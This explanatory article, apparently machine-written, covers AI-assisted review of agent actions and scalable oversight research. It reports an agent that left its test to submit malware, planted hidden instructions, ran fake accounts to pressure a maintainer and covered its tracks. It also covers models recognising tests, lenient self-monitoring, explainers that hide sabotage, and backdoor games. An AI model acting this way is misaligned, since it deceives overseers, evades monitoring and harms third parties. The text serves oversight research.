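# Using AI models to explain unfamiliar actions to human auditors, and checking the explanations

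## An action the auditor cannot judge

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They write software, draw up plans and send messages. A person has to approve or block some of these actions before they take effect, but often cannot tell whether an action is harmful. One response is to ask an AI model what harm the action would do, and then check its explanation. Research on this practice is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task.

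The actor is the AI system whose action is under review. The auditor is the human who must approve, block or escalate the action. The explainer is the model that the auditor asks why the action could be harmful. It may be a second model or the actor itself, answering a separate question. The judge is whoever reads the arguments and gives a verdict. Outside experiments, the judge is usually the auditor, but researchers often use a model instead because human judges are slow and expensive.

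### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tested how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, went outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of the case, reports that the agent submitted a malicious code change to a real software project that had no part in the exercise. The agent also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions, and it created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

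The conditions were unusual because AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, according to its *Incident Report*, the first public account. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs by the count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In some runs a faulty prompt had made the task look unsolvable by permitted means, but the agent also overstepped in runs with the right instructions. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

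The maintainer had help catching the change. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, had posted a warning that it contained a malware dropper, a piece of code that installs harmful software. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied that he was wrong and explained why in detail. Demir told Reuters, in a story that Carrier Management (2026) carried, that the replies made him wonder whether he had accused somebody unfairly. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no damage, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Both checks supported him. Meanwhile, the agent had altered the malicious code to cover its tracks, so anyone who joined the discussion late saw a different change from the one Demir had read.

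Demir's warning was an accusation, meaning an explanation that names a specific harm in the action. The fake accounts offered a clearance, a statement that somebody has looked and found no harm. Both were detailed, and for a while even Demir could not tell from the wording which to believe. The sandbox run gave him a witness, a concrete item such as an input, a line or a record that proves a claim when checked. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

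AISI's later experiments bear on whether a model can explain the harm in an action it would take. Järviniemi and colleagues took the running summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious change. They made up to 16 edits to the summary, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet connection, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16 edits, it kept attacking in every sample when allowed to continue. After the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

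Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and actions depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of the gap in three models.

These results give some support to asking a model about an action separately, since a model that would have taken the action anyway correctly identified the wrongdoing when it was asked and had the evidence in front of it. The reasoning that the acting model wrote as it worked was a poorer guide. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. For example, it inferred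 that a project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human developers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. An auditor who read only that reasoning would have found an argument that the action was acceptable, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such arguments can make misbehaviour harder for monitoring systems to catch.

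### Code changes, plans and messages

Most actions that auditors review are code changes, plans or messages. A code change is a proposed edit to a program, which the auditor sees as a list of lines to remove and lines to add. A plan is a series of steps that the agent proposes to take. A message is text that the agent proposes to send to a person or another system.

Code, plans and messages differ in how far an auditor can test them. An auditor can run code in a sandbox and watch what happens. Testing a plan means carrying it out, at least in simulation, and the harm may come from a combination of steps that each look harmless alone. A message affects whoever reads it, including the auditor. In July 2026, only the code change reached a reviewer before it could take effect. The agent's messages went straight to real people because AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation.

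An invented code change will serve as the running example. A web service keeps its users logged in by means of sessions. Each session has an expiry time, after which the service should ask for the password again. The service stores that time in milliseconds, counted from the start of 1970, which is a common convention. An agent proposes to replace the service's home-made clock function with the standard one in the Python programming language, and describes the edit as a tidy-up:

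```
-    if current_time_ms() > session.expires_at:
+    if time.time() > session.expires_at:
         reject(session)
```

The standard function returns the current time in seconds, about 1.8 billion in late 2026, while the expiry time is in milliseconds, about 1.8 trillion. The check tests whether the first number is larger than the second, which won't be true for roughly 57,000 years, so in practice sessions never expire. Anyone who steals a session token, or copies one from a shared computer, can use the account until its owner logs out, and perhaps after that.

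All the existing tests pass. One creates a fresh session and confirms that the service accepts it. Another is supposed to cover expired sessions, but whoever wrote it set the expiry time to zero for convenience. Since 1.8 billion is larger than zero, the new code correctly rejects that session.

A model reviewing this change might write that the handling of time looks fragile. That is a critique, a model's written account of what is wrong with a piece of work, but it gives the auditor little to check. An accusation is more specific, such as "Sessions never expire, because the code compares seconds with milliseconds." A witness for that accusation would be a session that should have expired an hour ago but is still accepted.

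The two lines don't show whether the agent made an honest mistake or sabotaged the service, but the auditor should block the change either way. Intent matters more when choosing which model explains the change. A trusted model is one that people have judged, on evidence, unlikely to deceive its overseers on purpose, and it is usually one of the weaker models available. An untrusted model is usually stronger, but nobody has ruled out that it would deceive them deliberately. The session change could also be a planted case, meaning that the organisation put it in the review queue, knowing it was harmful, to see whether its auditors would notice.

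### Too little time, too little skill, no concept

An auditor with sixty changes to review by the end of the day may approve the session change without opening the file that shows which unit the service uses. The auditor misses the error only for lack of time, and would find it with ten uninterrupted minutes.

Another auditor has the whole afternoon but lacks the skill to judge the two lines, because she has never worked in Python and does not know what the standard clock function returns. More time will not help her much, though a colleague who knows the language would spot the problem at once.

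The harm may also depend on an idea that neither the auditor nor any available colleague has. For example, an agent might exploit a regularity in a market or a biological system that no human has described. A reviewer without that idea could understand every line and still not see what the lines do together. The session change doesn't illustrate this, since every programmer knows that seconds and milliseconds differ.

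The explainer has to provide something different in each case. The hurried auditor needs a pointer to the right line. The unskilled auditor needs an explanation of how the function works and a way to confirm it. An auditor who lacks the concept first has to learn it from the model, which may have made it up.

There is a good argument that the problem is, for now, mostly a lack of time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects company statements that AI now writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The average Anthropic engineer also ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according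 to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

The percentages are imprecise. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* points out that OpenAI's figure could mean that AI tools write 80% of the lines, or that they only contribute to them, perhaps just through autocomplete.

Human review has thinned over the same period, at least where outsiders can measure it. Bodkin and colleagues studied public software repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the three quarters up to June 2026. In both periods, at least one other human formally reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI involvement. The share was usually somewhat lower for AI-assisted changes, although that gap disappears when changes are weighted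 by contributor. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes, and to 46% for the others.

| Measure in public AI repositories | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a human review, no AI detected | about 80% | about 80% |
| Changes with a human review, from accounts that submit in bulk by automation | about 50% | below 30% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, AI-assisted changes | 100 (base) | 36 |
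| Human comments per 1,000 lines, other changes | 100 (base) | 46 |

Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024, or nearly three times as much. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that larger amount of code, the comment rate would have fallen to about 35% of its old level, which is close to the observed figure for AI-assisted changes. The comparison is rough because the growth in code is a median per contributor and the observed comment rate is pooled, but it suggests that human attention stayed about constant while the amount of code nearly tripled.

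The study's results call for caution because comments are only a proxy for attention, and public repositories may differ from the laboratories' internal ones. The study also traced AI use in only 17% of changes by the end. That figure is a minimum, so the "other" group surely contains some AI-written code.

Most of the evidence from inside the AI laboratories is testimony. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change and that some people already feel human review is a bottleneck. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, posting as roon, who sees no choice but to have another copy of the model read the first one's output. Roon says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

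OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, saying that people still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy systems, and that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). Bodkin and colleagues reply that an intervention rate does not distinguish people who understood the code from people who saw a bad result and asked for another attempt. They think the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. They propose comprehension audits, in which developers must explain their own systems to an independent examiner.

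The opposing view is that people cannot understand some actions, however long they study them. A model learns from far more material than any person can read, and the patterns it learns may not match ideas people already have. If they don't, hiring more reviewers would not help in the cases that matter most. The July incident does not support this view, because malware and fake accounts are familiar techniques and a student recognised them. But the view is a forecast about stronger systems, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it because the incidents so far have been easy to understand.

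The two positions are also connected, because an auditor who stops reading code for lack of time may be unable to read it a year later. In randomised experiments cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn a new programming library and found that using AI impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that human researchers "are losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work that models drive.

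The term "scalable oversight" has been used for both worries. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training, which is largely about how much time people have. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills.

### From informed oversight to sandwiching

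Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the underlying difficulty in a 2016 essay, "The informed oversight problem". He was concerned with training in which an overseer scores an agent's actions and high-scoring actions become more frequent. For this to work, the overseer must be able to estimate an action's value as well as the agent can.

Let V(a) be how good an action a actually is by the overseer's standards, A(a) the best estimate of V(a) from all the information available to the agent, and O(a) the overseer's estimate. Informed oversight requires O(a) to be at least as accurate as A(a) for every action the agent might take. Otherwise, A(a) can be low for some action while O(a) is high, and training then rewards the agent for an action that is bad according to the agent's own information.

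Christiano's example was plagiarism. An agent that has to produce an original piece of writing might copy one, and copying from an obscure source is much easier than detecting the copy. Even an overseer who is smarter than the agent might not know where the text came from, and so couldn't tell whether it was original.

The same condition applies outside training, when the auditor decides whether to pass or block a single action. Suppose that the agent in the running example broke the session check on purpose. It knows that the change disables expiry, while the auditor thinks the change tidies up a clock function. A useful explanation would correct the auditor's mistake. But if the agent broke the check by accident, neither has noticed the error. The auditor's estimate of the change is then as good as the agent's, so the condition holds even though the change is harmful. Informed oversight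 protects against harm that the agent can foresee. An auditor would like to catch accidents too, which requires the explainer to find errors that the agent missed.

"AI safety via debate" (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one way to supply the missing information: two models argue against each other before a human judge, so each has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. It was unclear how to test such a proposal while models were weaker than experts at most tasks, because an expert could check the work directly.

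Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way around this in "The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models" (2021), and the method became known as sandwiching. It needs a task at which the model is better than a group of non-experts but worse than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model using the oversight method being tested, without help from the experts, who then grade the outcome. The non-experts stand in for future auditors facing a stronger system, who will have no experts to grade the results.

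Bowman and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in "Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" (2022). Participants answered difficult exam questions in specialist subjects and questions about long stories that they had too little time to read. These tasks imitate the situation of auditors who lack the skill or the time to judge an action. The participants could talk to a knowledgeable but unreliable chatbot, and were given no special procedure for doing so. With its help, they scored substantially higher than they did unaided, and higher than the chatbot did alone.

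That is encouraging for the session change, where the auditor lacks time or skill but a competent engineer could settle the matter afterwards. However, the chatbot in the experiment made mistakes without trying to mislead anyone. Sandwiching also requires experts who are more capable than the model and can mark its answers. No such experts exist for an action that depends on a concept no human has.

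## Choosing which model explains

Suppose the auditor of the session change can ask either a trusted model or an untrusted one about it. The trusted model is older and smaller. It might see that the clock function has changed but not connect this with the unit in which the service stores expiry times. The untrusted model is the newest on the market and would almost certainly notice the problem, but it might not report it, for instance because the actor is another copy of the same model.

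### What makes a model trusted

Nobody can read a model's intentions directly, so a developer who calls a model trustworthy has to argue from indirect evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, goes through the argument that Anthropic made for Claude Opus 4.6. The argument has four claims:

- Training of this kind is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
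- Tests found no sign of such goals.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
- The model is too poor at concealed reasoning and complex long-term planning to do ambitious harm while people monitor it.

The claims about hiding and planning depend on the model being weak, so they become less convincing as models improve. METR was already unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals. It also criticised the evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, which came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic employees. METR still agreed that the risk of the model's actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An older model has a longer record of this kind, which is a reason to choose one as the explainer.

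Tests also become less reliable as models improve, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to tell tests from real use grows with model size, following a power law, in four families of publicly downloadable models. These measurements come from inside the models, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that such evidence can partly reflect prompt format. The same paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it might be in a test.

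Anthropic's own audits support this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects the figures. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, an automated judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

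One test that METR reviewed is directly relevant to explainers. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 monitor another instance of itself and looked for cases where the monitor overlooked bad behaviour. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but the samples were small, an older Claude model did most of the grading, and METR expects that models can tell such scenarios are artificial.

Anthropic has become somewhat less confident over time that the risk from its models is very low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's summer 2025 models at "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to low, although it thought the evidence could still support the older rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several reasons why even the new rating could be too optimistic,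 including that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and that their tendencies may change suddenly with scale. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in its tests of unreleased models. Earlier, in May 2026, Jordan Taylor, writing in a personal capacity alongside AISI's research on the subject, judged that current oversight was decent and that growing capability was the main threat to it.

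A small model is not necessarily safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet a performance target and checked whether they broke rules to do so. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the larger model misbehaved in 12.5% of cases where the smaller one had behaved well. In the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the larger model behaved well in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one had not, and did worse than the smaller one in only 1.2%. A small model therefore needs its own tests before anyone calls it trusted. It must also be capable enough to give the auditor new information, since a critic generally helps only if it outperforms the judge at the task.

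### How much a weaker model misses

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the cost of using a weaker overseer. They had language models play games in which a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent, which they call the houdini. From the results they gave each model one Elo rating as a guard and another as a houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, and a fixed formula turns them into chances of winning:

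```
P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H - E_G) / 400))
```

Here E_G is the guard's rating in the game and E_H is the houdini's. With equal ratings, the guard wins half the time. If the guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and its chance of winning is 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 800 points behind, the chance is about 1%.

These ratings are specific to a game and a role. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. They assumed that a model's game rating stays flat until the model can play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once further ability brings no advantage. A 400-point gap in general ability can therefore correspond to a larger or smaller gap in game ratings. For example, if guards and houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched, and each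 general point adds half a game point for both, a guard 400 general points behind the houdini is only 200 game points behind and wins about 24% of the time.

Backdoor Code is the game closest to an auditor's work. The houdini adds hidden misbehaviour to a Python program. To win, it must keep the program passing its original tests, supply an input on which the program now gives a wrong output, and get the code past the guard, which reads the code with its comments removed. Guards had an advantage, since even the strongest houdinis barely exceeded 50% success against the weakest guards. But houdinis improved faster than guards as general ability rose.

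Stronger houdinis did better because they more often produced backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the guard. An auditor mostly sees changes that already work, so a weaker explainer may be at less of a disadvantage than the trend suggests.

In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the guard judges. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading judges. On BoolQ, another question set, the general ability of judges and debaters made little difference.

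Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate how well a chain of oversight would work. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, and they chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success. For a target 400 general points above the first overseer, the estimated success rate was 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 51.7% in debate. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while a guard that plays at random almost never wins the other games.

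The percentages are extrapolations from simple games, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge the limits. They told models to deceive, but training them to do so might produce more convincing deception. They simulated only single steps of oversight, not a whole chain, and Chatbot Arena scores are an imperfect measure of ability. The backdoors were often obvious to humans, and real attacks can spread over several files. In the debates, both sides argued as instructed, but advanced models might collude against the judge. The players were also models of the GPT-4o generation, which newer models have long since replaced. The formula is still useful for thinking about a particular pair of models, but an auditor would have to measure the ratings again.

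### Small models trained for one job

The lines that Engels and colleagues fitted describe general-purpose models. A model trained specifically to oversee others could do better than its general ability predicts, which would reduce the trade-off between trust and capability in choosing an explainer. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk for the research laboratory Transluce, Schwettmann (2025) proposes training specialised oversight agents on large amounts of safety-relevant data so that oversight keeps pace with stronger models.

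Choi and colleagues (2024) at Transluce fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to write short descriptions of what makes individual neurons in a language model fire. They trained it on descriptions that had scored well. To score a description, they had another model use it to predict when the neuron would fire, then compared the predictions with the neuron's actual activity. The fine-tuned model outperformed GPT-4, which is probably at least ten times larger.

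Describing neurons is very different from explaining code changes. But the training worked because a good description is hard to find and easy to check, and the same is true of many accusations. A developer could therefore reward a model for producing inputs that expose real flaws, without needing a stronger model to grade it. The developer would still have to watch for explanations that exploit the scoring. In the neuron experiment, for example, a description could score higher by being more useful to the predicting model than to a human reader. It is also unclear how to train a specialist for harms that even expert programmers fail to recognise.

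### Accusations and clearances

The choice of explainer matters less for accusations that an action is harmful than for assurances that it is safe. A single example proves that an action can do harm, so the auditor only has to check that the example is real. If the accusation is that a change to session handling lets expired sessions keep working, and a session that expired an hour ago still works, the accusation is true whether the explainer was honest, hostile or guessing.

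A clearance claims that no harmful case exists, which no example can prove. The explainer might attach a list of tests that the code passes, but the session change also passes all the existing tests. A formal proof can come close for a narrow property that somebody has written down, such as "the service rejects every expired session". Nobody can write down every harm a change might do, so in general the auditor has to rely on the explainer's skill and honesty.

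If an explainer clears 90% of harmless changes and 30% of harmful ones, its clearance divides the odds of harm by three, whatever they were beforehand. But if the explainer deliberately clears everything that a copy of itself has sabotaged, it clears 100% of those changes and 90% of harmless ones, so its clearance slightly raises the odds of sabotage. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of explainer she has should give its clearances little weight.

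A dishonest explainer can also mislead with true accusations. Asked about the session change, it might report that the edit leaves the old clock function unused, which is easy to confirm. The agent deletes the function, the auditor sees that the review found a problem and the agent fixed it, and she approves the change with the broken expiry check still in it. Her mistake is to assume that the explainer listed every flaw. An auditor should therefore treat a confirmed flaw as evidence about that flaw only, and check the corrected change as carefully as a new one. If the explainer names a serious flaw as a distraction, the auditor still blocks the change, though she may have less time for the rest of the queue.

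False accusations also take time to check. Ten for each of sixty changes, at five minutes apiece, would take fifty hours. Even an explainer that isn't hostile can produce them. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. In the runs where the prompt named an author, only 49% to 55% of the models' warnings were about vulnerable code. Random warnings would have done about as well, since half of the code was vulnerable. Some of the warnings about vulnerable code did not identify the actual flaw. The models had to explain themselves in at most ten words, which may have hurt their performance.

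An auditor can defend herself by refusing to read accusations that come without a witness. For code, a program can run the input offered as a witness and discard the accusation if nothing goes wrong, so most false accusations take no human time. True but trivial accusations would still get through, even in large numbers. Limiting the number of accusations per change and putting the most serious first would contain them, but could cut off an important one. Accusations against plans and messages are harder to filter, because there is often nothing to run.

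### Four arrangements

An auditor can combine trusted and untrusted models in several ways. The following table compares four of them.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted model alone | Its clearances carry some weight | It misses harms beyond its skill |
| An untrusted model whose accusations the auditor checks | It can find difficult flaws, and nobody has to believe it | Its silence means little, and checking takes time |
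| An untrusted accuser with a trusted checker | The checker removes bad accusations before the auditor sees them | The checker may reject a true accusation that it cannot follow |
| Several separately built models | One may report what another misses or hides | They may share the same blind spots |

For the session change, the most useful arrangement is probably an untrusted accuser with a trusted checker. The accuser, which is the stronger model, has to find the mismatch between seconds and milliseconds and supply an old session that still works. The weaker model only has to confirm that the session is past its expiry time and that the service accepted it.

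Some evidence suggests that small models are good at this easier job. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) asked 16 models with at most 14 billion parameters to mark other models' answers as right or wrong. The best was correct 89.55% of the time, and a model with 4 billion parameters reached 87.81%. However, each judge was given the correct answer. A checker that receives a witness is in a roughly similar position, but a small model that has to clear a change unaided is not. The top judges scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, so a small checker may be less reliable for messages than for code.

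### Leniency towards one's own work

The actor itself is the untrusted explainer that needs the least extra compute, because it has already read the relevant files. The simplest method is to let it finish and then ask, in the same conversation, whether the change is risky. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models by comparing the ratings a model gave its own action in the same conversation with ratings of the same action in a new conversation, where it was presented as coming from the user.

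Models rated their own work more leniently when they had just produced it. In one setting, instructions hidden in the code had led the model to write an insecure patch, and the model was then up to five times as likely to approve it. The leniency was greatest for bad work, where an auditor most needs an accurate rating. In a test on software patches, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch was rated above a randomly chosen failing one was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a new conversation, but 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, and 0 after committing the leak itself.

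The effect depended on the patch appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, and giving it more time to reason did not consistently help. A developer who tested the monitor on a fixed collection of patches might miss the problem, because the effect was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had written them.

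An easy remedy, which Khullar and colleagues recommend, is to move the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. AISI similarly found after the July incident that models often recognised an attack as harmful if asked about it separately. The experiments used short tasks, so leniency in long agent runs could be larger or smaller. A new conversation also doesn't address deliberate deception or errors the model would repeat on a second reading.

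### What the explainer should see

Starting a new conversation for the explainer means deciding what to include in it. The agent described the session change as a tidy-up, and an explainer that reads this description may examine the change less carefully. Shahriar and colleagues measured several influences of this kind by keeping the code the same and varying the text around it. On their summary measure, the average effect was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the result of an earlier scan, and 18.4% for the stated author.

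When the prompt told the models that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly, they found on average 25 percentage points fewer of the C and C++ vulnerabilities than with a neutral prompt. Warning them that a missed flaw could lead to a security breach barely changed the result. If an organisation complains to its explainer about false alarms, the explainer may therefore also report fewer real problems.

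Models responded very differently to an earlier verdict on the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 28 percentage points more of the vulnerabilities when told that an automated scan had marked the code vulnerable than when told that the scan had marked it safe, while GPT 5.2 found 9 points fewer. The stated author mattered mostly for the open models, which on average caught 18 points more when told that the code came from a newly hired junior developer rather than a principal security engineer. Claude's average hardly changed, but it caught 12 vulnerabilities only when the code was attributed to the junior developer and 15 only when it was attributed to the security engineer.

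False alarms rose about as much as correct detections, so more warnings did not mean better judgement. The surrounding text also affected detection more for flaws that require reasoning about what a program does than for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The session change belongs with the first kind, since each of its lines looks normal.

Shahriar and colleagues found that instructing a model to ignore the surrounding text was not a reliable defence, so it seems safer to remove the author's name, the author's account of the change and any earlier verdict before the explainer reads the code. For the same reason, a trusted checker should receive the accuser's witness without the accuser's argument. Laddha and colleagues gave judges the correct answer to compare with, and found that instructions to be lenient, strict or otherwise biased changed the top judges' accuracy by at most 0.55 percentage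 points. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that a model is less easily biased when it has something concrete to check.

The auditor can also remove too much context. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that judges did damage when they reviewed answers to a task they could not see, and nearly as much when they saw the user's request but not the constraints on the answer. For the session change, the explainer needs the requirement that sessions expire and the file that defines the expiry time, but not the agent's view that the edit is a tidy-up.

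### Shared blind spots

Asking several models to explain the same action can help, because one may report a flaw that another hides or overlooks. Models from different developers are presumably less likely than copies of one model to cooperate in a deception, but they still overlook many of the same flaws.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated AI judges' errors are, using pairs of answers for which the better one was known. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right much more often, 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors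 had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

An auditor who relies on several explainers risks having them all miss the same harm. Two judges that each err in 8% of cases would err together in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent, but in about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Using models from different companies does not solve this, since frontier judges from different providers had almost the same average correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models from Google (0.40). Question difficulty, measured by the open models' errors, did not explain the pattern, and Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause.

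The problem may get worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities rise, even after accounting for the fact that accurate models agree more often. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models, which grade work against set criteria, tended to make errors in the same places. Some of these shared errors may be disputable, because the human graders who set the standard sometimes disagreed.

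The choice of explainer should also take the actor's errors into account. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer too. If an agent confused seconds with milliseconds, an explainer from the same model family is a poor choice for finding the mistake.

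Mixing strong and weak models offers the best prospect of independent evidence. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. This didn't always make the majority vote more accurate. On one of the two sets of questions, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. The small judges were wrong about a third of the time, so they could outvote better ones. An auditor who collects reports of faults doesn't need a majority, however. If a small trusted model finds an expired session that still works, the change is faulty even if stronger models have cleared it.

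## Writing an explanation that can be checked

If an auditor asks a model only whether a change is safe, the answer may be fluent but impossible to check. She will learn more by asking for specific items she can look up or test.

| Ask for | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The place | Open the right file, step or sentence |
| The mechanism | Follow how the action leads to the harm |
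| The triggering condition | Recreate the situation in which the harm occurs |
| The consequence, in terms she cares about | Decide how much the harm matters |
| Pointers to evidence | Confirm each fact at its source |
| What would show the claim false | Look for a fact that would clear the action |

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a similar list to test models on altered code. They asked each model for the documented behaviour, the behaviour that had replaced it, the smallest input or state that distinguishes the two, and the responsible lines of code. They did not ask what would show the claim to be false. An auditor has good reason to add that question, because it makes the explainer state its assumptions.

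A model that reviewed the session change might write this:

> This change modifies how a security-sensitive part of the login system handles time. Inconsistent time handling is a well-known cause of session vulnerabilities and could give attackers access to user accounts. Someone should review the session logic carefully before merging.

Or it might write this:

> The changed line compares seconds with milliseconds. `time.time()` returns seconds since 1970, but `session.expires_at` holds milliseconds. For any real expiry time, the current time is therefore always the smaller number, so the service never rejects the session for its age. Anyone who steals a session token can use the account at least until the owner logs out. You can check both units in the Python manual's entry for `time.time()` and the line in the login code that sets `expires_at`. The existing test for expired sessions passes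 only because it sets the expiry time to zero. The claim is false if the login code stores seconds, if other code rejects old sessions first, or if the service rejects a session that expired an hour ago.

Everything in the first explanation is true, but it would also be true if the agent had multiplied the new time by 1,000, which would have made the edit harmless. An auditor can quickly test an explanation by checking whether it would still be true of a corrected version of the change. If it would, the explanation doesn't identify the harm.

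The second explanation would no longer be true if the code were corrected. The hurried auditor can use it to find the right line, and the auditor who has never used Python can learn from it what the function returns. The explanation could also be wrong, for instance if other code rejects old sessions first, and the auditor would know where to look. She can check most of it by trying an expired session.

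### Explaining plans and messages

Sun and colleagues use a shorter, three-sentence form for decisions that an agent makes midway through a long task. The first sentence begins "The agent" and describes the decision, the second begins "This" and gives the consequence, and the third begins "The user should confirm whether". The record of the agent's work must support every factual claim. If the record shows only that the agent tried to delete a file, the explanation may not state that the file is gone.

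The form suits plans. Suppose an agent proposes five steps to cut a company's storage costs. Step 2 moves the nightly database backups into a cheap archive folder, and step 5 sets that folder to delete files after seven days. Each step looks reasonable alone. An explainer could write:

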